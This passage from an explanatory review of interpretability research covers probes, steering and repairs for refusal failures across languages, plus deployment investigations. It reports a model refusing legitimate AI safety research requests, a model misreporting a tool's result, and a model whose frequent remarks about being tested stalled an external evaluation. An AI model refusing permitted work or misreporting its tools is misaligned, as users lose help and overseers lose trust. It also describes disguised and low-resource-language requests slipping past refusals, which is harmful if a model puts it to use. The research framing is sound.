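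Their repair, HARC, fine-tunes the model so that both signals rise on harmful requests but not on harmless ones. In Llama, the average success rate of four kinds of disguised request fell from 43.0% to 9.2%, and wrongful refusals on a set of harmless requests fell from 10.9% to 3.5%. Ordinary training on the same examples lowered the success rate to 15.7% but raised wrongful refusals to 23.9%. HARC helped least with requests hidden in program code, whose success rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%. These requests had produced almost no harm signal in the original model, and Chua and colleagues explain that their training can only amplify an existing signal. Here the failure looks more like missing the harm than not acting on it.

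### Harmful requests in 23 languages

Languages provide a natural test, because a request keeps its meaning in translation. In their study of refusals in languages such as Swahili, Aziz and colleagues sorted 23 languages by their share of text on the web. Ten had plenty of text, seven had a moderate amount, and six had little (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). In the middle group, the models refused 78.9% of harmful requests. These are the refusal rates for the first and third groups:

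| | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless, high-resource | Harmless, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 28.8% | 0.9% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 70.3% | 1.7% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 32.5% | 0.6% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 43.9% | 1.1% | 9.8% |

Aziz and colleagues' harmfulness direction still had an AUC above 0.85 in most languages, and even the weakest combinations of model and language were far above chance. They read the states at the final token, where Zhao and colleagues found that states mostly reflect the model's decision whether to refuse. But the direction must also carry information about harm. In Amharic, for instance, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so a signal that reflected only the decision could hardly have separated the two.

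Adding the direction to the model's states restored many of the missing refusals, though low-resource languages needed a larger amount. Their repair adds the direction to prompts that a classifier judges harmful and removes it from the others. To build the classifier, they compute a harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages and give every prompt ten scores based on these directions. They then train a logistic classifier on the scores, using examples from the ten languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts from the target language.

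They measure success by selectivity, the percentage of harmful requests refused minus the percentage of harmless ones refused. A model that refuses everything has a selectivity of 0. The averages over the six low-resource languages were:

| | Unmodified | Classifier without target-language examples | Classifier with 32 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
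| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

Two earlier steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer, averaged 33.6 and 6.8 when given the same examples, both below the unmodified models' 34.0, so beating them means little. The gain of about 20 points over no intervention is a better measure, and it is substantial. A classifier calibrated only on high-resource languages made Llama worse, which shows that the target-language examples can be essential.

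Of the harmful requests that Gemma still answered, the classifier had labelled 93.7% harmless. Of those that Qwen still answered, it had labelled 67.8% harmful, and the model answered them even with the direction added. Llama's failures were split almost evenly between the two kinds. A better threshold would therefore fix most of Gemma's remaining failures but not most of Qwen's, where the problem seems to arise between the harm signal and the refusal. Some of Qwen's failures may simply be due to adding too little of the direction, since Aziz and colleagues set the amount using high-resource languages, and low-resource languages need more.

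The refusal rates are probably all a little too high. Another language model classified each reply as a refusal or not, and people who checked 600 of its classifications disagreed with 45. In 32 of those 45, the model had wrongly counted the reply as a refusal. This doesn't affect the AUC figures, which use the prompts' labels.

### The case for a weaker harm signal

Aziz and colleagues were responding to a different explanation. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared refusal directions computed in 14 languages and found that they were nearly parallel. A direction from English also affected refusals in the other languages. They concluded that the languages share a refusal mechanism, but that models often fail to separate harmful from harmless requests outside English, which leaves the refusal signal too weak. Results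 were worst in Yoruba, where three models answered 56.6% to 82.9% of harmful requests, compared with 0.4% to 9.6% in English.

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the work on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages:

| | Harmful requests answered | Answered with the English refusal direction added | Silhouette score |
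|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | – | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |

The silhouette score measures how well two groups separate. If a is a state's average distance to the rest of its own group and b is its average distance to the other group, the state's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. The overall score is the average across all states. It is near 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap. By this measure, harmful and harmless requests are much less separated in the languages where the model rarely refuses.

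But a low silhouette score can occur with a high AUC. Suppose two harmful requests have the states (1, 10) and (1, −10), and two harmless ones have (0, 10) and (0, −10). The first number separates them perfectly, so a probe that uses it has an AUC of 1. The silhouette score is −0.47, because the second number varies far more and is unrelated to harm. Real states have thousands of numbers, most of which depend on things other than harm. Ivanova's scores therefore don't contradict the AUC figures of Aziz and colleagues, though the drop from English to Bashkir suggests that harm accounts for less of the variation in Bashkir.

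Adding the English refusal direction roughly halved the share of harmful requests that the model answered in Tajik and Bashkir. Ivanova links this limited effect to the weak representation of the two languages in the training data. Because adding a refusal direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests, the result is poor evidence about whether the model noticed the harm. It mostly concerns how readily the model can refuse in those languages.

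### Twin prompts and a different result for Yoruba

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) found evidence for both explanations in *Minionese*, a July 2026 study of three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in 18 languages. For each of 385 harmful prompts, they wrote a harmless twin with the same structure and length. For example, one prompt asks for a letter inciting violence towards a group, and its twin asks for a letter encouraging peace. Probes trained on such twins have few shortcuts available, like the role probes trained on identical text under different tags.

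In the three better-resourced of the four language groups, the probes reached an AUC of at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards. The third group includes Swahili, in which two of the models answered about 95% of harmful requests. The harm was evidently present in those models' states but didn't lead them to refuse. In the least-resourced group, the probes for Yoruba and Zulu fell almost to chance in the late layers of all three models. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that in these languages the harm representation itself collapses.

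Ifebi and colleagues also sorted the failures by type. Most were "mixed", meaning that both the harm signal and the refusal signal were weak. A few in the least-resourced languages were "upstream", with too little harm signal to begin with. None were "downstream", with a strong harm signal and a suppressed refusal signal. These labels depend on the cutoff for the refusal signal, which they set at 0.95. Because states differ in scale between layers and models, another cutoff could change the labels, so the absence of downstream failures isn't very informative.

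The two 2026 studies reach the same result on Swahili but seem to differ on Yoruba, for which Aziz and colleagues still found a usable signal. Part of the reason may be that Aziz and colleagues took their harmless prompts from a set of everyday instructions, which differ from harmful requests in topic and style as well as in harm. A direction that partly detects crime as a topic would do well on that comparison but worse on twins. Their tests on two other collections of harmful requests don't remove this doubt, because they drew the harmless prompts from the same set.

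The layers also differ, since Aziz and colleagues read the states in a middle layer and the near-chance results come from late ones. Both findings could therefore be true of the same model. The harm information would then be present in the middle of the network and disappear later, which isn't an encoding failure.

The difference between harmful requests and their harmless twins might disappear because of the token position. Ifebi and colleagues also read the states at the end of the prompt, where the decision to answer or refuse dominates. Llama answered every harmful request in Yoruba. If it was about to answer the harmless twins as well, the decision was the same for both, and a probe at that position could fail even if earlier states had encoded the harm. A probe at the last token of the request itself would be a better test. Translation could also be the cause, since the twins differ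 in only a few words, and a poor machine translation of those words into Yoruba or Zulu would erase the difference before the prompt reached the model.

### Is a lowered score an encoding failure?

The lower harm scores in low-resource languages could arise in two ways. All scores in a language might shift down together, or the harmful ones might move closer to the harmless ones. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 6, and that scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5:

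| | Average, harmful | Average, harmless | Harmful requests refused | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8 | 2 | 91% | 0.998 |
| Second language, all scores shifted | 5 | −1 | 25% | 0.998 |
| Second language, weaker signal | 5 | 2 | 25% | 0.92 |

Both versions of the second language have the same refusal rate for harmful requests, and an AUC above 0.85 is consistent with either. If the model were repaired by setting its threshold halfway between the two averages, it would handle 98% of requests correctly in the version with a uniform shift, but only 84% in the version with the weaker signal.

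A uniform shift is a readout failure, like the offset that made a small model answer YES to every logic problem. If the signal is weaker, the states are missing some of the information, so the failure is partly in encoding.

The refusal rates strengthen the suspicion that the harm signal is weakened as well as shifted. If all scores had only moved down by the same amount, the models would refuse fewer harmless requests too. Instead, refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.1% in high-resource languages to 9.8% in low-resource ones. Part of this rise comes from Yoruba, in which Qwen refused 39.8% of harmless requests and 43.5% of harmful ones, but the low-resource average without Yoruba is still 6.5%. The models may have refused some harmless requests because they didn't understand them, but noisier or weaker harm scores would also explain these refusals. The repair by Aziz and colleagues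 still works in many cases because a weakened signal can be strong enough for a classifier with a better threshold.

### A shared harm signal and a late refusal

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, argue that a larger model, Sarvam-30B, detects harm but fails to act on it when it gives unsafe answers. Its makers built it for English and the major Indian languages, and it reasons in writing before it answers. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers replace the single MLP with many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them.

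Kompella and Mahajan computed a harmfulness direction in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, using 100 harmful prompts and their harmless counterparts. At layer 11 of 19, the cosine similarity was 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages, so the model represents harm along almost the same direction in all six. But cosine similarity does not measure the strength of the signal. The distance between the harmful and harmless averages was 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the other languages, and probes were about 7 percentage points more accurate in English. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the gap in refusals is not a failure to detect harm, but their figures don't rule out a weaker signal as a contributing cause.

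They then compared the model's states for requests it refused and requests it answered. The difference was small in the early layers and very large in the last ones. At every layer, it was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction (a cosine of at most 0.10). The near-perpendicular angle fits the finding that harm and refusal are separate signals, but it is limited evidence because unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

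Steering showed that the harm signal does affect refusal, though not within a single pass through the layers. Adding the harmfulness direction once, at layer 10, briefly raised the scores of refusal words, but the effect was gone by the output. Adding it again at every generated token made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same size produced refusals in about 13% of the harmful cases. The researchers infer that the decision to refuse builds up as the model writes.

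In the last layer, the experts add to the refusal score and the attention heads subtract almost as much. Halving the output of the whole attention block brought back refusals for 54% of the harmful requests that the model had answered. The model became only about 9% worse at predicting ordinary text (measured by perplexity) and refused only one of 35 harmless requests. Doubling the output of the experts more than doubled the perplexity and produced garbled replies. Editing single attention heads had no effect.

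These results identify an easy place to intervene, but they don't show that the last layer causes the gap between languages. The attribution covers requests that the model refused, so it explains how the model writes a refusal but not why it refuses less often in Tamil. Changing the last layer also affects the output almost directly, so it could work wherever the fault arose. The routing of tokens to experts is a better clue. At layer 11, the experts most associated with harm in English overlapped considerably with those in the Indian languages (0.43 on a scale where 1 means identical sets). In the last layer, the overlap was 0.03, no more than expected by chance. Kompella and Mahajan call this a candidate mechanism.

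A second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, answered 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English. It has a similar pair of opposing components in its late layers. Amplifying the experts there raised refusals by at most 24 percentage points, and amplifying them further broke the model.

### Reasoning models that stop short of refusing

A decision that builds up while a model writes can also change before the model finishes. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked a refusal signal through the written reasoning of several models. They trained a logistic probe on the last layer's states to tell refusals from normal replies, then applied it at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

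In models that often answered harmful requests, the probe's score rose during reasoning and stayed about as high as in safer models. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, the fixed template that closes the reasoning. Models with good safety records, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop. Yin and colleagues conclude that the unsafe models detect the harm and produce an internal signal to refuse, but that something suppresses this signal at the end.

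The evidence that the model recognized the harm is stronger than the evidence that it was going to refuse. In the training data, all the refusals were replies to harmful requests and all the normal replies came from ordinary conversations, so the probe could have learned to detect harm as easily as refusal. A high score during the reasoning may mean only that the text is about something harmful. The drop at the closing template would then mark where the states begin to reflect the decision, as Zhao and colleagues found at the end of the prompt. In that case, the model recognized the harm but may never have been heading toward a refusal. A probe trained only on harmful requests, some refused and some answered, could help tell whether it was.

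Yin and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drop. They used the probe to score each attention head's contribution at that point and found a few heads that strongly lower the refusal score. Switching off 3% of the heads reduced the share of harmful answers to below 10% in the unsafe models, so these heads clearly affect the outcome. But Yin and colleagues chose them because they lower the refusal score, so removing them may well increase refusals of harmless requests too. They acknowledge that such interventions can damage other abilities and that other components may compensate.

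For a lasting repair, they turned to training. They measured the size of the drop for each example in a safety dataset and trained two models on only the 700 examples with the largest drops. The models are versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 and 7 billion parameters:

| Training examples | Harmful answers, 8B | Harmful answers, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% |
| Full dataset (about 40,000) | 2.5% | 1.0% |
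| Chosen by a safety model (about 5,600) | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| Largest drops (700) | 5.0% | 3.0% |

The small set worked nearly as well as the full one and reduced accuracy on a reasoning benchmark slightly less. If the models already detect harm and only need to act on it, a few hundred examples could plausibly be enough. But the comparison doesn't include 700 random examples, so the benefit may come from the small amount of training rather than from selecting examples by the size of the drop.

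## Failures in deployed systems

Most of the studies above used open models and hundreds of prompts chosen in advance. A company investigating its own product often starts with a single odd transcript, and the fault may not be in the network.

### Working out 24 and writing 48

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 describes an episode from training in which the model had to find the area of a triangle. Its written reasoning reached −½S = −12, so the area S was 24, but it kept writing 48. It flagged the mistake, corrected it and wrote 48 again ("I keep writing 48 by accident"). The final reply derived 24 again but gave 48 as the answer. Anthropic calls this behaviour answer thrashing.

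Anthropic often saw this failure on problems with a wrong answer key. Part of the training rewards the model for correct answers, but the key for this problem listed 48, so training rewarded a wrong answer. The model had apparently memorised 48 as the response to this text, while its reasoning still led to 24.

Two tools supported this explanation. The first relies on *features*, which come from a separate network trained to rewrite each internal state as a sum:

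state ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction and each a is its strength, and nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers label a direction, or feature, by the texts in which it is strong and the output tokens it makes more likely. An attribution graph then traces which features contributed to later features and to the final logits. Anthropic traced the answer "48" back to a "say 48" feature that was already active in the problem statement, before any reasoning, so an arithmetic error is an unlikely cause.

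The second tool, an activation oracle, is a copy of the model that Anthropic fine-tuned to describe internal states in prose. For a token in the problem statement, its description included "the standard answer is 48". This is weaker evidence, because the oracle was made from an early version of the same model. If that version had already memorised the problem, the oracle might have identified the triangle and produced 48 from its own memory. The card also does not report a test of whether the model would write 24 with the "say 48" feature switched off.

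This is a readout failure by the definitions used here, because the model writes the right result in its reasoning. But the failure seems to originate in a response that the problem's text triggers before the reasoning starts.

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview revised the diagnosis. Thrashing also occurred on variable names in code, where a wrong answer key is an unlikely cause, and Anthropic now suspects memorised sequences more generally. A wrong answer key may still explain the triangle problem, but correcting the answer keys would leave some of the thrashing in place. Thrashing occurs in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6. The model usually recovers, though it sometimes gives up and returns an empty answer.

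Both cards also report internal signs of emotion. In Opus 4.6, a feature for panic and anxiety was active in many thrashing episodes. However, it was active in about 0.5% of all reinforcement learning episodes, which is many times the rate of thrashing that the two cards imply. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic averaged over 40 examples and found that representations of stubbornness and outrage rose when the wrong word first appeared and fell when the model recovered. This timing suggests that these representations were a reaction to the error rather than its cause.

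### A false report that looked like a lie

In one of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose answer is 491, but the model reported that the tool had returned 491. An initial analysis found features related to bugs and deception, so Anthropic investigated whether the model was trying to deceive the user.

The attribution graph suggested a simpler explanation. The model had worked out 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool. When it wrote its report, attention to the tool's result supported a number ending in 92, but attention to its own earlier result more strongly supported one ending in 91. This is a computation failure because both numbers were available and the model retrieved the wrong one for a report on the tool's result. It resembles the sycophancy that Chen and colleagues traced to retrieving the wrong option.

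Deception features became active only on the tokens after "491", too late to have produced that number. The activation oracle also described the text at that point as deceptive. When Anthropic had the model continue the conversation as the user, it wrote questions such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" The model's states evidently marked the report as false once it was written. A developer who had seen only the deception features might have trained the model against lying, which might not improve how it retrieves a tool's result. The graph covers only one episode, and other false reports of this kind could have a different cause.

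Anthropic used the same tools on early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one prompt, the writer began by mentioning that their mother was asleep in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. A feature for Russia became active at the word "next", before vodka appeared in the text. In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the oracle's descriptions included the language long before the model used it. So the fault seems to start with a guess about the user, not with the choice of output tokens. But the model switched languages in all five transcripts. If it makes similar guesses about users it answers in English, the guess alone doesn't explain the error.

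A third investigation examined why the model sometimes refused legitimate requests for help with AI safety research. Features for harmful and deceptive requests were active on the user's text before the reply began, and Anthropic concludes that the model did classify the requests as harmful. If so, the fault was in the model's judgement of harm rather than in an oversensitive link from that judgement to refusal. This is hard to establish from the example, though, because the user wanted to disguise tests so that a model couldn't recognise them. Features for deception might respond to that topic even if the model judged the request harmless.

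### The seahorse emoji

In September 2025, people noticed that chatbots asked for a seahorse emoji would say they were printing one, print a fish or a horse instead, then correct themselves and try again. Unicode, the standard list of characters that computers can display, has no seahorse emoji. SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark* was inspired by a post about ChatGPT 5, which it dates to 6 September.

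Theia Vogel, an AI researcher, used the logit lens to study the behaviour in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) reports that Vogel found late layers build something like "seahorse + emoji", and that the final step can then only output the closest token that exists. Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025) quotes a similar explanation by Brian Huang.

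Invented numbers show how this would work. Suppose a state has three numbers, for sea animal, horse and emoji, with the values (3, 2, 3):

| Token | Its column in the unembedding | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 6 |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 5 |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 5 |
| Seahorse emoji, if it existed | (1, 1, 1) | 8 |

The last row isn't in the vocabulary, so the model prints a fish. Spicker argues that the model's knowledge is correct and the limit is in its output, so more factual training wouldn't help.

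Whether the seahorse emoji error is a readout failure depends on what counts as the right answer. A byte-level tokenizer can spell any Unicode character, even one without its own token, but Unicode has no seahorse emoji to spell. The right answer is therefore that the emoji doesn't exist, and the lens readings give no sign that the model had reached that answer. On this view, the model mostly expresses a false belief accurately, and the last step adds only the wrong emoji.

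Vogel seems to allow for this as well. *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* quotes Vogel's suggestion that models may believe in the emoji because so many people do, or because so many other sea animals have one. Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* describes a widespread false memory of it among people. (A Toshiba word processor from 1988 did have a seahorse among its built-in pictures.)

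The two accounts are compatible because the false belief explains why the model answers "yes" and the missing character explains why a fish follows. They suggest different repairs, and the evidence favours correcting the belief. In Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, five models, including GPT-5.4, answered no. Their vocabularies still can't contain the emoji, but a model without the false belief has no reason to try to print it. One of the models cited web pages, so its answer may not reflect what it learned in training.

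The lens readings are also weaker evidence than they seem, because "seahorse" and "emoji" both appear in the request, and the layers might well combine them even in a model that is about to answer no. Running the lens on a model that answers correctly would test this. The lens requires access to a model's internal states, so of the models that Spicker lists (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini Pro and Llama 3), Vogel could have used it only on Llama 3. For the others, the explanation is an extrapolation from similar behaviour.

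Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* quotes a third explanation, that the tokenizer causes the error by splitting "seahorse" into "sea" and "horse". That would be an encoding failure, but a model that encoded the word incorrectly should also have trouble describing the animal.

### Faults outside the network

In August 2025, some users began to report that Claude's answers had got worse. Willison (2025) notes accusations that Anthropic was deliberately saving money on running its models. Anthropic denied this. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traced the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the models. The details below come from that postmortem and InfoQ (2025).

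| Fault | Main models affected | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August |
| Unlikely tokens given high probability | Opus 4 and 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25–28 August for Opus, until 2 September for Sonnet |
| Errors in finding the highest-scoring tokens | Haiku 3.5 | almost two weeks |

The third fault affected top-k selection, in which the software keeps only the k tokens with the highest scores and samples one of them. To save time, Anthropic's servers used an approximate search for the top tokens, and a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, made the search return wrong results. Suppose the scores are 9, 8, 3 and 1, and k is 2. The software should choose between the first two tokens, but if the search misses the token with a score of 9, it may return those with 8 and 3. A poor word can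 then enter the reply even though the network scored every token correctly. A probe or lens applied to that step would find nothing wrong with the model, though the bad word would affect later tokens.

At first, Anthropic couldn't tell the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. It began to investigate in late August because the complaints persisted and became more frequent. The three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports didn't point to one cause. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), added Opus 3 to the models affected by one of the faults as late as 12 September.

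The second fault had the clearest symptoms, such as Thai or Chinese characters in English answers. It began with a configuration change on 25 August to servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. Customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms didn't have the problem, which is good evidence that the weights didn't cause it. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September and added tests for unexpected characters. On 4 September, it corrected the rules that assign requests to servers, to fix the routing fault. The selection fault followed a code change, also on 25 August, that was meant to improve how the software chose tokens but instead exposed the compiler bug.

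A foreign word in an English answer can come from a server fault or, as in early versions of Opus 4.6, from an incorrect inference about the user. Retraining the model would be a reasonable response to the incorrect inference, but it would not fix a server fault.

In February 2024, a related fault made ChatGPT produce garbled text for several hours. As in the previous case, the model's weights hadn't changed, and OpenAI traced the fault to low-level code that gave wrong results on some chip configurations after a change meant to improve the service.

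Complaints that a model has become worse can also result from changes to the product built around it. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reported six weeks of declining quality. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three separate product changes, including one to the model's reasoning effort. Each change affected a different share of users on a different schedule. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company could immediately confirm that its API, the interface through which other software uses the model, was unaffected.

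In all these cases, users judged the model by replies that had also passed through software they couldn't see. In August 2025, someone outside Anthropic could have compared answers from Claude Code with those from the API, or answers from Anthropic's own service with those from another platform. A consistent difference would have suggested that the weights weren't the cause, though different settings or hidden instructions can also change the answers.

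### What developers and outsiders can see

Ordinary users see only the text. Some APIs also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which can distinguish a few of these faults. If the reply contains a token that isn't among the likely ones, the fault may be in the selection step. If the listed probabilities are strange, the fault arose earlier. An outsider can also use the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to calculate an output margin and check for the kind of bad threshold that Villuri and colleagues found.

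Other experiments, such as Chen and colleagues' study of sycophancy, require the researcher to write the start of the model's reply. The API for Opus 4.6 no longer lets users do this, according to Anthropic.

Official testers may get early access to a model, but little time with it. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 4.6 for three working days. The model refused 26% of safety research tasks, compared with about 60% for two earlier models. In Anthropic's own test, which used different tasks, refusals fell from around 60% to 14%. The institute's result supports the finding that refusals had become rarer, but it isn't evidence for or against Anthropic's explanation that the remaining ones come from a misjudgement of harm. Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of misalignment, received two versions in late January 2026. It gave no formal assessment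 because the model mentioned the possibility of being in a test so often that Apollo expected to learn little without long further experiments.

Researchers without access to a company's model can study open ones. The public website Neuronpedia, for example, displays features from inside Llama 3.3 70B. But results from open models may not carry over to the company's model. Earlier work reported that Claude could detect changes to its own internal states, but *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* did not find this ability in Llama. The post suggests that Anthropic's training may explain the difference. It also cites work by Vogel and others that used a more lenient measure on open models, so the choice of test may explain part of the disagreement.

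Developers can combine a model's internal states with records that can't be obtained by analysing the network. The "say 48" feature suggests that Opus 4.6 had memorised an answer, but only the training data showed that the answer key was wrong. In the 2025 incident, the dates of server changes were decisive. Outsiders have access to neither the internal states nor these records, so they can't repeat the investigations and have to rely on the cases and evidence the company chooses to publish.

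## Trials of repair: when the fix matches or misses the cause

A developer can test a diagnosis by trying a repair that should work if the diagnosis is correct. If a model has the right result internally but doesn't express it, strengthening the internal signal for that result should correct many wrong answers without changing the right ones, while changing the tokens should do little. Several repairs described earlier also test a diagnosis this way. GlitchPatch fixed errors by changing only tokens, a new threshold corrected most of a small model's wrong YES-or-NO answers, and a calibrated refusal classifier restored some of the refusals missing in low-resource languages.

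A success counts for less if the same repair would also have worked on a different fault. The rule for updating the odds on a diagnosis is

odds after = odds before × (chance of this result if the diagnosis is right ÷ chance of this result if it is wrong)

Suppose a repair works 90% of the time when the readout is at fault and 80% of the time when something else is. If the repair works, that multiplies the odds that the readout is at fault by only 1.125 (0.9 ÷ 0.8). If it doesn't work, those odds halve (0.1 ÷ 0.2). So a failed repair can be more informative than a successful one, provided the researchers carried it out well.

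### Missed hazards in patient messages

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to repair models' errors in medical triage, the sorting of urgent cases from routine ones. They gave models 400 short patient cases, of which 144 contained a hazard such as an overdose, a drug interaction or a risk of suicide. The models replied in free text, and software counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By that count, Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%) and correctly left 84.4% of the harmless cases unflagged.

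A linear probe on Qwen's internal states separated the hazards from the harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model "knows" about the hazards but doesn't act on what it knows, which would be a readout failure. They tried four ways of correcting it, one of them on a second model, Steerling-8B. These are the best results for each method, with a random control for the first:

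| Method | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting hazard concepts | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Setting random concepts | Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Correction vector, layer 22 | Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Correction vector, layer 23 | Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

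Steerling-8B processes its input through 33,732 named concepts that a user can turn up or down. Oddly, the best setting in the first row turned the hazard concepts off, and turning off random concepts corrected more cases, so the edits probably just disturbed the model. Nearly all the concepts had values close to zero even in normal use, so they may contribute little to Steerling's output.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that finds features like those Anthropic used in its investigations. Basu and colleagues trained one on Qwen's states, found 3,695 features associated with hazards, and set the top 20 to the average values they had in detected hazards. No outputs changed, even at twice those values. They suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. However, this kind of edit also replaces the model's state with the autoencoder's inexact approximation of it, which should have changed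 some outputs by itself. None changed in the control with random features either, though the same replacement should have had an effect there too. Accepting compensation as the cause would first require evidence that the edit reached the model and was large enough to matter.

The last two rows describe nearly the same method. In both, Basu and colleagues subtracted the average state for missed hazards from the average state for detected ones, then added a multiple of the difference at the last token. The version at layer 22, which they call activation patching, is steering as defined here because it adds a fixed vector and copies nothing from another run. The trial therefore compared three approaches, not four.

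The best steering raised detection from 65 to 80 of the 144 hazards (55.6%). This gain is uncertain for three reasons. First, the vector was derived from the same hazards used to test it. Second, the study tested no random vector at the strength that worked best, although at half that strength a random vector corrected 3 cases and broke 9, so the direction probably does matter. Third, the study does not report how many of the 256 harmless cases the steered model flagged. That count matters because a vector that made every reply sound more urgent would also raise detection.

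### Does the model know?

The failure of steering would count against a readout diagnosis if the evidence for hidden knowledge were solid. But that evidence is weaker than an AUC of 0.982 suggests, because the cases came from two sources:

| | Hazards | Harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a physician | 132 | 68 |
| Real patient messages | 12 | 188 |

A probe that detected only whether a physician had written the text would do well on this set. There are 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs of a hazard and a harmless case. In 24,816 of them, a physician wrote the hazard and the harmless case is a real message, so this probe would rank them correctly. In another 11,232, both cases have the same source, which counts as a tie. It would get the remaining 816 wrong. Its AUC would be

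(24,816 + ½ × 11,232) ÷ 36,864 = 0.83

The source of the cases can't explain the whole result, though. An AUC of 0.982 means that only about 660 pairs were ranked wrongly. Even if all of those were among the 8,976 pairs in which a physician wrote both cases, the AUC within that group would still be about 0.92.

The wording of the cases is a more serious problem. One physician wrote all 200 invented cases, and the probe used the average of the states at all the input tokens. Its AUC was already 0.964 at the earliest layer, and later layers added less than 0.02. The states at the earliest layer have hardly begun to combine information across the text, so their average is little more than a record of which words occur. A classifier trained on the words alone might have done nearly as well, in which case the probe's AUC would not show that the model recognized the danger to the patient. Training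 the probe on the physician-written cases and testing it on real messages would be a better check, but the real messages include only 12 hazards, so the result would be very imprecise.

Basu and colleagues also report a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. They subtracted a sensitivity of 45.1% from an AUC of 98.2%, but the two measure different things. Sensitivity depends on the threshold and AUC does not, so a model that ranked every case perfectly but had a threshold too high to detect anything would show a gap of 100 points. For a yes-or-no decision, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity (the share of harmless cases correctly passed), which for Qwen is (0.451 + 0.844) ÷ 2, or 0.65. That reduces the gap to 0.33, but the comparison still puts the model at a disadvantage, because a yes-or-no answer discards any difference in how strongly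 the model leaned each way.

The phrase list also missed many detections. Qwen often wrote "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which wasn't on the list. A refined list raised Qwen's sensitivity from 45.1% to 72.9%, so Qwen had apparently flagged about half of the 79 "missed" hazards using other phrases. These misses may bias the comparison between steered and unsteered replies, although Basu and colleagues say they affect both equally. The correction vector was built from the same classifications, so it may partly represent a choice of phrase, and some of the 19 corrections may be cases where the model gave the same advice in words that the software recognised.

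The trial lacks a baseline from the model's own output scores, like the one Villuri and colleagues used for logic problems. After each case, a researcher could ask the model whether the case contains a hazard and record the margin between its scores for "yes" and "no". If the margin's AUC were close to the probe's, the fault would be a bad threshold, and a new one fitted on separate cases might well correct more than 19 hazards without changing the network. If the margin's AUC were near 0.65, the threshold would not be the problem. The information might be present in the network but not reach the output, or the model might never have combined the facts into a judgement.

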